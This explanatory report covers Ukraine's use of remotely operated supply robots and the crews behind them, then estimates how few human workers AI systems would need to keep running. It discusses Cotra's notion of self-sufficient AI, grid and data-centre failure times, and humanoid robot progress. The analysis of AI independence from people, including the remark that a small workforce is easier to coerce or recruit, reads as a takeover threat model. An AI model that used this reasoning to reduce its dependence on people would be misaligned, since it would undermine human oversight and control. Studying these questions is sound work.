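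Most containers still travel inland with a human driver. In spring 2025, Aurora, a US company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks, it agreed to the truck manufacturer's request to put an observer back in the driver's seat. The observer was not there to drive, so the truck could have made the trip without one.

Drivers also couple trailers, check tyres, refuel and deal with breakdowns. A haulier that removes its drivers has to give those jobs to depot staff and roadside mechanics. Each of these workers can look after many trucks, so the haulier should need fewer people overall, but a walkout at one depot could delay every truck that stops there.

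The container may go to a warehouse before it reaches the factory. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. It employed about 1.5 million people at the time, including drivers and office staff. Many of the robots carry shelves to workers who pick items off them, so comparing the two totals doesn't show how many workers could leave before deliveries stopped. As in factories, hours of human work would be a better measure, here counted per container.

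### One load of ammunition, from depot to trench

Ukraine has gone much further than most armies in taking drivers out of its supply vehicles. It uses uncrewed ground vehicles, land robots that people usually operate remotely, to carry supplies, casualties or weapons. They completed more than 100,000 logistics and evacuation missions between January and 20 August 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The ministry counted 16,676 missions in June (later given as 16,664), according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026). The year's total reached 203,019 by the end of November, including 31,769 that month, or one every 82 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026).

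Units earn points for these missions that they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to record every run and perhaps to split one load into two. Specialists at Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology body, verify the results. Most of the growth is probably real, because the number of units using ground robots also rose from 117 to 230 between January and May.

Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes how supplies reach the front without robots. Large trucks take them to distribution points in the rear, and soldiers then move them to smaller and smaller vehicles before carrying them the last stretch on foot. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* follows a night run by a robot team from the 92nd Assault Brigade near Kharkiv. Together, the two accounts show who does each part of the work:

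| Stage | Without a robot | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to a distribution point | Truck driver | Truck driver |
| Towards the front | Pickup driver | Van driver, who brings the robot |
| Last few kilometres | Rider on an all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, then soldiers on foot | Remote operator and navigator |
| At the position | The soldiers who carried the load | Soldiers who come out of a dugout to unload |

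On the Kharkiv run, the van driver carried a shotgun in case Russian drones found him. Because jamming often disables satellite positioning, the team navigates by trees, towers and roads, using video from a small drone overhead. The robot reached the front in less than an hour. As it returned, the team spotted another of its robots, which had broken down with its cargo, and sent a third robot with a hook to tow it back. Robots can't reach some forested areas, so soldiers there carry supplies the last stretch by hand.

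Ukraine says it aims to use robots for 100% of its frontline logistics. Frontline logistics is only the last part of the journey, so even if Ukraine succeeds, it would still need the truck driver in the table's first row.

### How many people each robot needs

A run like the one near Kharkiv takes at least six people: the van driver, the operator, the navigator, the camera drone pilot, and two or more soldiers to unload. The Lowy Institute (2025) likewise describes ground robots as labour-intensive, with a team of soldiers typically supervising and supporting each mission.

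Whether a supply robot saves labour depends on what it replaces. The Termit, a common Ukrainian model, carries around 200 kg, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026). If a soldier on foot carries 20 kg, one trip by a Termit replaces ten soldiers' trips. But a pickup truck could carry more with only one driver, so a robot that replaces a truck probably needs more labour than the truck did. Ukraine accepts the extra labour because Russian drones destroy so many trucks and kill the people in them.

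One Ukrainian unit used a single Termit for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours a trip, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. If every mission in November had taken that long, with an operator and a navigator each time, the two jobs would have required about 312,000 hours of work, equivalent to roughly 1,560 people working 200 hours each that month. The true number could be a good deal lower, since the Kharkiv run was much shorter.

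Mechanics are harder to count per vehicle because each one works on many machines. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions to repair both flying drones and ground robots. It also describes a Lithuanian repair vehicle in which two technicians with a 3D printer and welding equipment can work near the front for two days.

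There is also no standard number of communications staff. When Kyiv Post visited the 3rd Assault Brigade in November 2025, one member of its operations centre was watching more than 25 video feeds from ground and air drones. Evacuating one casualty usually meant coordinating half a dozen or more parts of the brigade, including the drone crews, the rear security troops and the hospital.

Some people still have to enter the danger zone on foot to recover robots. When a robot runs out of power or sinks into mud, soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade may walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to retrieve it, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. Even if a robot got stuck on only one trip in ten, retrieving it could regularly expose people to drones.

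### Which of these people could stop supplies

Robot operators are fairly easy to replace. Frontliner describes a 54-year-old soldier, call sign "Sid", who learned to operate a ground robot in several days, though he had hardly seen one before. Training used to take months. Sid says that soldiers at the front sometimes go several days without food or water before a delivery. If a position could hold out while a replacement trained, losing an operator would cause hardship but might not interrupt the defence. Losing every operator in a brigade would be much worse, because experienced instructors are in short supply, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026).

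Mechanics probably take longer to replace. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that about 200 models of ground robot are in use and units have to modify almost every one before it can work. The 92nd's team needs about a week to adapt a new robot. A unit can simplify the work by buying from one or two manufacturers, but then a missile strike on a factory or a missing shipment of Chinese parts could leave it without robots. Buying from many manufacturers avoids that danger but requires mechanics who understand a dozen different systems.

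The robots also need replacing so often that the supply line depends on the people who build them. Near Kupiansk, a robot that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now lasts three or four, a commander says in Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*. By August, Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 robots for the year, about one for every nine missions its robots completed by the end of November. That order would have been far too small if robots everywhere lasted only three or four missions.

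Remotely controlled robots also depend on whoever runs the communications network. Russian troops used to control many of their robots through Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX. After unregistered terminals in Ukraine were blocked in February 2026, most Russian units had to go back to radio, which hills and jamming can interrupt. The Insider reports that some operators now have to stay beside their robots. In this case, a decision about network access disrupted transport, as a drivers' strike might once have done.

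When robots run short, an army can send people again. Ukraine says it has hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses are forcing Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's separate count is only 3,213 since 2022, so the larger number is somewhat doubtful. Still, an army can recover from a loss of robots in this way only if it has kept its trucks and drivers, and some of the people it sends will be killed.

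### What the 80% and 90% figures describe

Claims that robots carry 80% or 90% of Ukraine's frontline supplies come from particular units and places. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, ground robots handled about 80% of frontline logistics in July and August 2025. Their share fell to about 50% when worse weather made the ground harder to cross and the unit ran short of equipment, according to the Odessa Journal's *Up to 80% of cargo deliveries are carried out by ground drones*. The brigade also uses heavy flying drones and says the two kinds of machine together supply all its forward positions, so soldiers may not have carried the other half.

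Drones can make the same share of deliveries in two brigades but carry very different amounts of cargo. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones* reports that drones also make about 80% of frontline deliveries in one air assault brigade, where they carry only 10–12 tons a month. The 3rd Assault Brigade's ground and air drones carry up to 40 tons a week.

The 90% claim has become slightly broader as it has been repeated. The Modern War Institute applies it to the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, while The Insider traces it to an airborne corps and limits it to certain areas of the Pokrovsk sector. Robots there lasted an average of only two trips, so the place with the highest share was also one of the places where robots lasted the shortest time.

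Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that ground robots handle roughly 80% of all Ukrainian frontline logistics. That is very hard to believe, because a battalion commander told Euromaidan Press in June 2026 that most brigades had no specialised ground-robot unit. A national percentage would also require a count of everything that trucks, flying drones and soldiers deliver, but the ministry's mission totals cover only ground robots. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports a more recent estimate, from November, that is also about 80%, but it comes from one battalion commander and covers only the Third Army Corps.

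According to Bidochko, a 2024 General Staff model estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. The Modern War Institute writes that robots have already reduced casualties by that much. If both mean the same figure, the Modern War Institute is presenting an estimate as an actual result.

### What autonomy would change

A remotely operated vehicle still needs a driver, who works at a screen instead of in the cab. That driver can still refuse, although a colleague in the same room could take over the controls within seconds. A fully autonomous vehicle would choose its own path and need no driver.

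One way to tell whether a vehicle is autonomous or remotely operated is to see what it does when the connection fails. Most of Ukraine's ground robots stop, sometimes in a crater or on an open road. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Defence Ministry, said in May that connectivity limits their use more than hardware does. Bidochko writes that most systems described as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

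*Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a recent test of partial autonomy in which a robot covered almost 20 km with nobody steering. Troops still had to scan the route beforehand, and the map would not show craters made after the scan. A crew also remained on duty to watch for mines and Russian drones.

Letting one person supervise several robots would save more people. Today each additional drone generally needs another operator. Suppose a brigade has five robots out at once, each with an operator and a navigator. If one supervisor could manage all five, the brigade would need nine fewer people at the controls, but just as many van drivers, mechanics and soldiers to unload. If that supervisor refused, it would also affect five deliveries instead of one. To do without these other workers too, the army would have to automate loading, unloading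 and repair. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists loading and unloading among its near-term priorities, along with navigation without satellites and automatic switching between communications channels.

Cost may delay the use of robots that drive themselves. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that crossing a battlefield without a driver takes a great deal of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive, and putting it elsewhere brings back the vulnerable connection. If a robot survives only three missions, the cost of its computer is spread over those three, so an operator with a few days' training may be cheaper. Better protection or cheaper computers could quickly make the self-driving robot the cheaper option.

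### What the United States and China have fielded

The US military is putting more emphasis on autonomy than Ukraine, but on a far smaller scale. It committed more than $115 million to ground robots in fiscal 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026), citing Defense One. The Marine Corps and the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment are spending nearly $25 million on more than a dozen Overland AI vehicles for logistics and defence against drones. That could be as much as $1.9 million a vehicle, compared with about $10,000 for the robots the 92nd's team uses, though the US price may include support. Overland AI's chief executive, Byron Boots, says the vehicles should be able to complete a mission when cut off from communications, as soldiers are expected to.

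These purchases fall far short of routine resupply by robot. The Army has also set up an organisation called Mission Autonomy to combine existing systems for tasks that include resupply and casualty evacuation. However, two earlier Army robot programmes stalled over cost or survivability. The Marines have an uncrewed vehicle in a regular unit, but it launches anti-ship missiles and doesn't carry supplies.

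Chinese state media say that China's military has fielded armed ground robots and begun training with them, according to Kyiv Post. This is evidence about combat robots, so it doesn't show how many drivers and loaders the Chinese army could do without.

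## Estimating the smallest workforce AI systems would need

An estimate of the minimum workforce, the fewest people who could keep a given set of AI systems running, has to begin by stating which systems it covers and for how long. The people who support an AI system work in thousands of places, and most of them also serve other customers, so they are harder to count than the half-dozen people behind a robotic supply run in Ukraine.

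### Self-sufficient AI and its weaker versions

The extreme case is a workforce of zero. In January 2026 Cotra defined an AI population as self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The population includes the AI systems and the infrastructure that supports them, including chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots to maintain it all. Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until the AIs reach hard physical limits. A population that could only run its existing copies until the last chip failed would not qualify.

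The definition depends on both what AI can do and what people have deployed. For example, an AI system might be able to run a power station through robots while the utility still employs people and has bought no robots. If everyone died, the AI would know how to keep the power on but would lack the robots to do it. Cotra acknowledges that it might find a creative solution. She prefers a definition that includes deployment because she expects the AI industry to adopt capable systems within a couple of years, and anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

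A self-sufficient population of AI systems would have to repair its buildings, cooling and power supply just to keep running. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would need more chips, which means more quartz, wafers, fabs and power stations. Over longer periods, it would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from its own industry and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

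In their conversation, Cotra and Lee also discuss weaker milestones, which Cotra expects to be more useful for policy. One is based on how many people a given AI population needs, and another on how skilled those people must be, since AI systems could direct people who know nothing about the job. Headcount and skill can change separately. Cotra wants to know whether the number of people needed is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, partly because a small group is easier to coerce or recruit.

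A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, measures dependence on people by how much an industry's output would fall if they stopped doing any of its work, instead of by headcount. In every major industry, that drop has always been 100%. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. Adequacy could easily go unnoticed because, for example, the owner of a fab that could run at 5% of its normal output with nobody there would have no reason to try it.

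### Employed, needed to keep going, needed to grow

Published employment figures usually show how many people work in an industry now. Fewer people may be enough to keep its existing equipment running, but expanding the industry may require many more.

In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, building new ones takes far more workers than running existing ones. JLARC, the audit commission of the state's legislature, estimated that more than 8,000 people, including contractors, worked full time operating data centres there in the 2023 fiscal year. Building and equipping new ones directly employed about 35,000 people a year, more than four times as many. About 28,000 of those were construction workers, most of whom were not needed to keep existing servers running.

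The other 7,000 made and installed equipment, but some of their work is upkeep, because data centres typically replace their computers every five years. Even a data centre that never grows needs about a fifth of its machines replaced each year.

It is harder to say how many of the 8,000 operators are necessary, but pandemic planners have asked the same question about other industries. According to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), about 90% of the staff at a water treatment plant are critical, and a refinery would have to shut if it lost 30% of its people. If data centres are similar, Virginia's would need roughly 5,600 to 7,200 operators.

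Any estimate of the smallest workforce also needs to state the period it covers. A data centre might run for an afternoon with nobody in the building, but it would need electricians and cooling technicians to run for a year, and also the people who make chips to run for a decade.

### A procedure for counting

1. Choose the AI population and the period.
2. List the layers that support it: data centres, power, chips, materials, transport and robots.
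3. Find out how many people work in each layer.
4. Remove the work that serves other customers.
5. Mark the people with rare skills and the jobs that somebody must do in a particular place.
6. Add the people who feed, house and treat the rest.

The assumed size of the AI population matters because today's population is already large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how much research OpenAI's chips could do if its AI systems were as good as human experts. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. Those chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for this estimate being ten times too high or too low. An AI population a hundredth of that size would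 still be formidable, and might need far fewer people to sustain it.

Excluding work done for other customers is the hardest step. One method is to assign data centres a share of energy workers equal to their share of electricity use. The Economic Policy Institute's *Essential workers by industry, 2019* counts about 1.33 million essential energy workers in the United States. Data centres use about 4.4% of the country's electricity, so they would be assigned about 58,000 of those workers. This method is reasonable for work that grows with volume, such as mining coal, but not for a control room, which needs nearly the same staff whether it serves a whole region or one data centre.

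Small suppliers cause a similar problem. *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post by dnhkng, points out that a company making light-sensitive chemicals for chip factories may also sell to carmakers and medical-device firms, and might close the product line if those customers disappeared. So an analyst who removes the carmakers' share of the work from the estimate may be describing a supplier that could not exist. The argument holds in a market economy, but an AI system or a government that did not need to make a profit could keep the line open.

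Rare skills and fixed places often go together. Ebbs (2020) reported in *To keep the lights on during COVID-19 emergency, power company workers sequester* that in spring 2020, 37 employees of the company that runs New York's grid moved into trailers and motorhomes at two of its sites so that COVID-19 could not keep them from work. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) explains that experienced operators are highly skilled and hard to replace, which is why a grid company would take such a step. It also found very little research on the human side of grid resilience, since most studies deal with storms and cyberattacks. The 37 were well short of the grid's minimum workforce, which also includes people for power stations and lines, but counting them as ordinary energy workers would miss their importance.

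An AI system that depended on people would also depend on whoever kept those people alive. The Economic Policy Institute counts 55 million essential workers, about 28 million of them in food, agriculture and health care. A small workforce would need only a small part of that support.

### One layer worked through: American data centres

Estimates of how many people work in US data centres differ by a factor of about 44, mostly because they count different jobs.

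At the low end, Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people in the US had permanent data-centre jobs in 2024. The group divided its estimate for Virginia, about 7,600, by the state's share of national capacity, about 33%. It campaigns for a moratorium on new data centres, and a low figure helps its case, but using JLARC's figure of 8,000 for Virginia would give a similar total, about 24,000.

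The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) gives a middle estimate of 501,000 workers for 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. These figures cover an official industry category that also includes web hosting and data processing, so they include programmers at web-hosting companies who never enter a data center.

At the high end, PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), commissioned by the industry's association, counts 1,005,080 direct jobs in 2024. It excludes utilities, builders and equipment makers but includes parts of neighbouring industries that provide similar services. PwC's previous report counted 603,000 jobs in 2023, according to Food & Water Watch. The new report counts 1,004,780 for the same year, so a change of definition added about 400,000 jobs to the count.

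PwC estimates that Virginia has 49,000 direct jobs, which is six times JLARC's estimate but only about 5% of PwC's high national figure. If a third of the machines are in Virginia, most of the people in PwC's national count can't be looking after machines.

The low figure is therefore the better guide to how many people must be physically present. It probably leaves out some necessary workers, such as engineers who keep networks running from an office elsewhere. But AI systems are more likely to take over that computer work soon than physical work such as replacing a pump.

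Estimates per site also vary. Data-centre representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. George Mason University's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) also gives 50, but it draws on JLARC's study, so it adds little independent support. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026) writes that sites typically have more than a thousand workers as operations begin and grow. Pitcock is a senior vice-president at Oracle, which builds such sites. At 50 workers per building, a thousand people would staff 20 buildings.

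Construction may explain much of the gap. A campus can take five years or more to build, and a single building needs up to 1,500 workers at peak, so builders may outnumber operators long after the first servers are switched on. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* supports lower figures. It compared places that got a large data centre with places where a developer announced one but cancelled it, and found that the first large data centre in a place added roughly 100 to 200 local jobs.

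The low figure of 8,000 also suggests that this layer is small worldwide. According to JLARC, northern Virginia had 13% of the world's reported data-centre capacity in 2024. If data centres elsewhere employed people at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about 62,000. That is slightly too high for 2024, because the 8,000 covers the whole state, but the industry has grown since. Even 200,000 would be a tiny part of the tens of millions of people whom Cotra thinks AI systems now need, so nearly all of them must work in other layers.

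### How long each layer would last without people

If everyone vanished, the layers would fail at very different speeds. The table shows roughly how long each might keep working if the others kept supplying it. Only the power estimate comes from someone who has run the equipment; the rest are inferences from how the work is done.

| Layer | Time without people | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
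| Transport | None, where people drive or operate cranes | No drivers or operators |
| Materials | None at most mines, though stocks would remain | No miners |
| Power | About a day for most of the US grid | Unanswered alarms, lack of fuel |
| Robots | Days | Breakdowns |
| Chip factories | Weeks before output fell | Missed maintenance |
| Data centres | Perhaps months | Failed cooling and electrical parts |
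| Chips already installed | Years | Gradual failure |

The chips would probably last longest. Suppose they fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, the middle of the range that AI Impacts gives. The fraction still working after *t* years is then e^(−t/6), which is 85% after one year, 61% after three and 19% after ten. If chips wear out with age instead, nearly all might survive three years and then fail at around the same time. Six years may also be too low an estimate. Owners often replace computers because faster ones are available, so a five-year replacement cycle doesn't show that the old ones stopped working.

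An AI population that could shrink would have much longer. At the same constant failure rate, 1% of the chips would still work after about 28 years. If one developer's chips can do the work of 20 million researchers, the remaining 1% could do the work of 200,000, provided they still had power and cooling.

Transport and most mining would stop at once, but chips that are already running don't need them from hour to hour. They do need power and cooling, and power would almost certainly fail first. The most detailed estimate of how soon is in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, where Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-station control rooms, answers a joke question. Una writes that a coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and that many coal plants would shut themselves down within 12 to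 18 hours. Gas pipelines would keep their pressure for one to three days, a nuclear plant might run for a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric dam for days or weeks.

The grid as a whole would fail sooner than its best plants, because each plant that drops out puts more strain on the rest. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within hours even though operators were working to prevent it. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. National Geographic likewise says fossil-fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous supply of fuel. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una was writing, so the timing would be different now, but gas plants depend on pipelines that might not keep running much longer than coal plants would.

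If the grid failed, a data centre could run on its own generators until the fuel ran out, but its network connections might fail sooner. According to Practical Engineering (2022), most telecommunications facilities have batteries for only four to eight hours, although important ones often have generators as well. A data centre that still had power could therefore lose contact with robots it was directing elsewhere, including those bringing it diesel.

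Cooling would fail first only where the power stayed on, for example next to a dam. JLARC says data centres have hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that need replacing as they break. If a data centre had 400 such parts, each lasting ten years on average, about 40 would fail each year, or one every nine days. Backup equipment would take over after the first failures, so the building might run for months before it overheated. Nobody appears to have published a test of how long a large data centre can run without people.

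These estimates assume that everyone disappears without warning and nothing takes over their work. An AI system that could already operate the control rooms would keep the power on longer. Una thought that human operators with some warning could cut off parts of the grid, ignore minor alarms and keep power going until fuel ran short. Coal plants typically held enough fuel for 45 to 60 days, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. Much of the control-room work is watching screens and adjusting settings. If software did that work, the power supply would be limited by physical jobs, such as pushing coal onto a conveyor or repairing a line, instead of by unanswered alarms.

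### Tens of millions or a few thousand

Cotra guesses that AI systems now need tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this. They disagree about how far the number could fall before it reached zero. Cotra thinks a few thousand people could plausibly be enough eventually, working alongside millions of robots and doing the odd jobs the robots couldn't. Lee thinks it would take far more, though he isn't sure whether the number is in the millions or hundreds of millions.

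Lee argues that AI systems would need human workers in many different places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs help. Robots might do 99% of the work at each place, but a person would still have to be there for the last 1%. There are many such places because a modern economy has so many products, each with so many inputs.

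If AI systems need 30 million people today, automating 99% of the work would leave 300,000, as long as output stayed the same and the remaining work could be pooled. Reaching 3,000 would require automating 99.99%. Even 300,000 is optimistic, because Lee's sites are scattered across continents and people can't pool work between them.

How much it matters that sites are widely scattered depends on how long each job can wait. If 10,000 sites each need one day of human work a month, stationing one person at each takes 10,000 people. If faults need attention within the hour, somebody must be on duty at every site day and night, which takes about 42,000 people working 40 hours a week. But if the work can wait for a visitor who spends a day travelling each way, about 1,500 people could do it. Spare parts, stocks and duplicate machines would let more jobs wait, so an AI system that planned ahead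 could reduce its need for people without better robots.

Lee gives another reason to doubt that AI systems would need thousands of human workers for long. If an AI population needed only a thousand human bodies, he says, it could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. This suggests that the number might fall from thousands to zero quickly. The argument works only if crude robots can do the last jobs well enough. If those jobs need a sense of touch that no robot has, more robots won't help.

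The supply chain could also become narrower. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that a superintelligent AI would not have to reproduce the whole economy first, because it could take over existing machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories. One reader of AI Impacts' argument similarly objected that it overlooks obvious partial fixes. For instance, a capable system with one remotely controlled robot might run a few chips from solar panels and car batteries. That would keep some AI running, but it would not meet Cotra's definition unless the surviving AI systems could go on to make new chips. They would also be relying on skills they had never tested.

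The starting figure of tens of millions depends on how workers are counted. The Economic Policy Institute's totals for energy, transport and warehousing, critical manufacturing, and communications and IT add up to about 10.4 million US workers. Including workers in the other countries that supply chips and materials could easily bring the total to tens of millions. But if data centres account for the same share of this work as of electricity use, 4.4%, they need only about 460,000 of the US workers. This estimate is crude, because electricity use is a poor guide to how much transport or manufacturing data centres need, and they do much besides AI. The larger figure is closer to the number who would have to keep working tomorrow, because a road network can't run with 4.4% of its workers, while the smaller is closer to what an AI population might need after reorganising the economy around itself.

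There seems to be no full count of the workers AI systems would need. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra said she was still "craving" a detailed map of what people and robots each do throughout AI production, and wanted to track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. Some of the information may already be in emergency plans. US health agencies urge organisations to work out which staff they would need in a pandemic, and ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends planning to house key workers on site, as New York's grid company did. A utility that has decided which workers to house has counted the minimum staff it needs. But such plans usually cover weeks or months, so they would leave out the people who make replacement transformers and chips.

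## Estimating how soon machines could do the remaining work

AI systems will need far fewer people only if machines can do the miscellaneous jobs that remain after other work is automated, such as fitting a seal in an etching machine or climbing a telephone pole. Building a special machine for each of these jobs is rarely worth the cost, so most forecasts are about general-purpose robots, which can do many physical tasks, including ones their makers did not plan for. Many of these robots are humanoids, whose roughly human bodies suit buildings and tools made for people.

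Six things have to improve: the robots' hands and sense of touch, their reliability in finishing a job, their running time between repairs, their cost, their ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and the number that factories make. In late 2026, their general skill was improving very quickly, but there was little public evidence about how often they needed repair.

### A humanoid on a car production line

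In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Google DeepMind tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. A second model kept track of the overall job.

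The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran. If it made one attempt a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a worker needed a minute to fix each failure, one worker could look after about 25 robots. So a 96% success rate may be enough to replace most of the people who do this job, but not all of them. A robot that noticed its failures and tried again could do better, since at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 99.84% of the time, but a second attempt would not help if the first had jammed the line.

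Picking up brackets requires little dexterity. Google DeepMind's previous model, introduced in July (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*), had mixed results on harder tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot with multi-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 44% at tying a bin bag and 36% at screwing in a bulb. Screwing in a bulb is probably harder than unscrewing one because the robot has to line up the thread first, much as a technician has to seat an O-ring.

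The November model did better on several tasks of this sort. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The company ran these tests itself and chose the baseline. Humanoid Guide reports 32% for a dustpan task in July, so the 0% probably comes from a different robot or set-up, and the jump to 52% may exaggerate four months of progress.

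Robots may not need hands as good as ours. People farm, weld and work in construction using split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. Lee argues that if robots were cheap and reliable but had bad hands, owners could fit their machines with bigger knobs. The hardest jobs to redesign are those that people do by feel where they can't see, such as fastening a connector behind a panel in an old plant. Fabs and power stations have many such places.

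### Tasks nobody trained the robot to do

A robot that replaces a technician also has to cope with the unexpected. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this by giving general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes.

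This test is more relevant than a higher score on a familiar task because its practice rounds require the trial-and-error learning that Cotra expects of AI systems without human experts. But practice is much easier in a simulation, where dropping a part does no damage and the robot's motors don't wear out.

How well a language model controls a robot also depends on how engineers connect the two. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a pre-trained controller. On a real two-armed robot, however, GPT-6 Astra did best when it chose movements directly from camera images. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of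 ready-made motions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. Picking out objects on a table requires much less balance and coordination than walking around a factory, so the two findings are compatible.

Language models still have trouble with some ordinary physical skills. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles. A robot working alone would have to discover such small pieces of tacit knowledge without a hint.

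Robots have improved unusually fast since the summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and measures the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share took a year to rise from 17% to 25%, then reached 43% three months later. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year.

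Three months is a short period for projecting a year ahead, and two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, account for much of the jump. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it gains from interest in the subject, but it acknowledges that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. A longer record shows the same trend as Playground's index. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published household challenges he considered very hard. Robots beat them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

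### Repairs, cost and numbers

A high success rate doesn't show how long a robot will last. Lee imagines one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. If the repair took a week, the owner would need two robots for every job, plus somebody to do the repairs. Forecasters have had to assume a working life instead of measuring it. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) tests working lives from five to 20 years, and notes that the bank Morgan Stanley assumes owners will replace humanoids every eight years.

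Some humanoids are already cheap to buy. The Unitree G1 lists at $13,500 and 1X's NEO at $20,000, though both are light machines that could not do heavy industrial work. Running them may cost more. In Toropov's tests, the language model alone cost about $5 an episode. A robot that did 12 such jobs an hour would cost $60 an hour to control, more than twice what the best-paid US labourers earn. That cost will probably fall as models get cheaper.

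Production of humanoid robots is small but growing. Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, when the world had roughly 10,000. Figure and 1X have opened factories that can make about 10,000 a year and plan to reach 100,000 within a few years. Such plans often slip. Tesla, for example, missed its target of 10,000 for 2025. The total stock of robots, most of them far less versatile than humanoids, took six years to double, growing about 12% a year.

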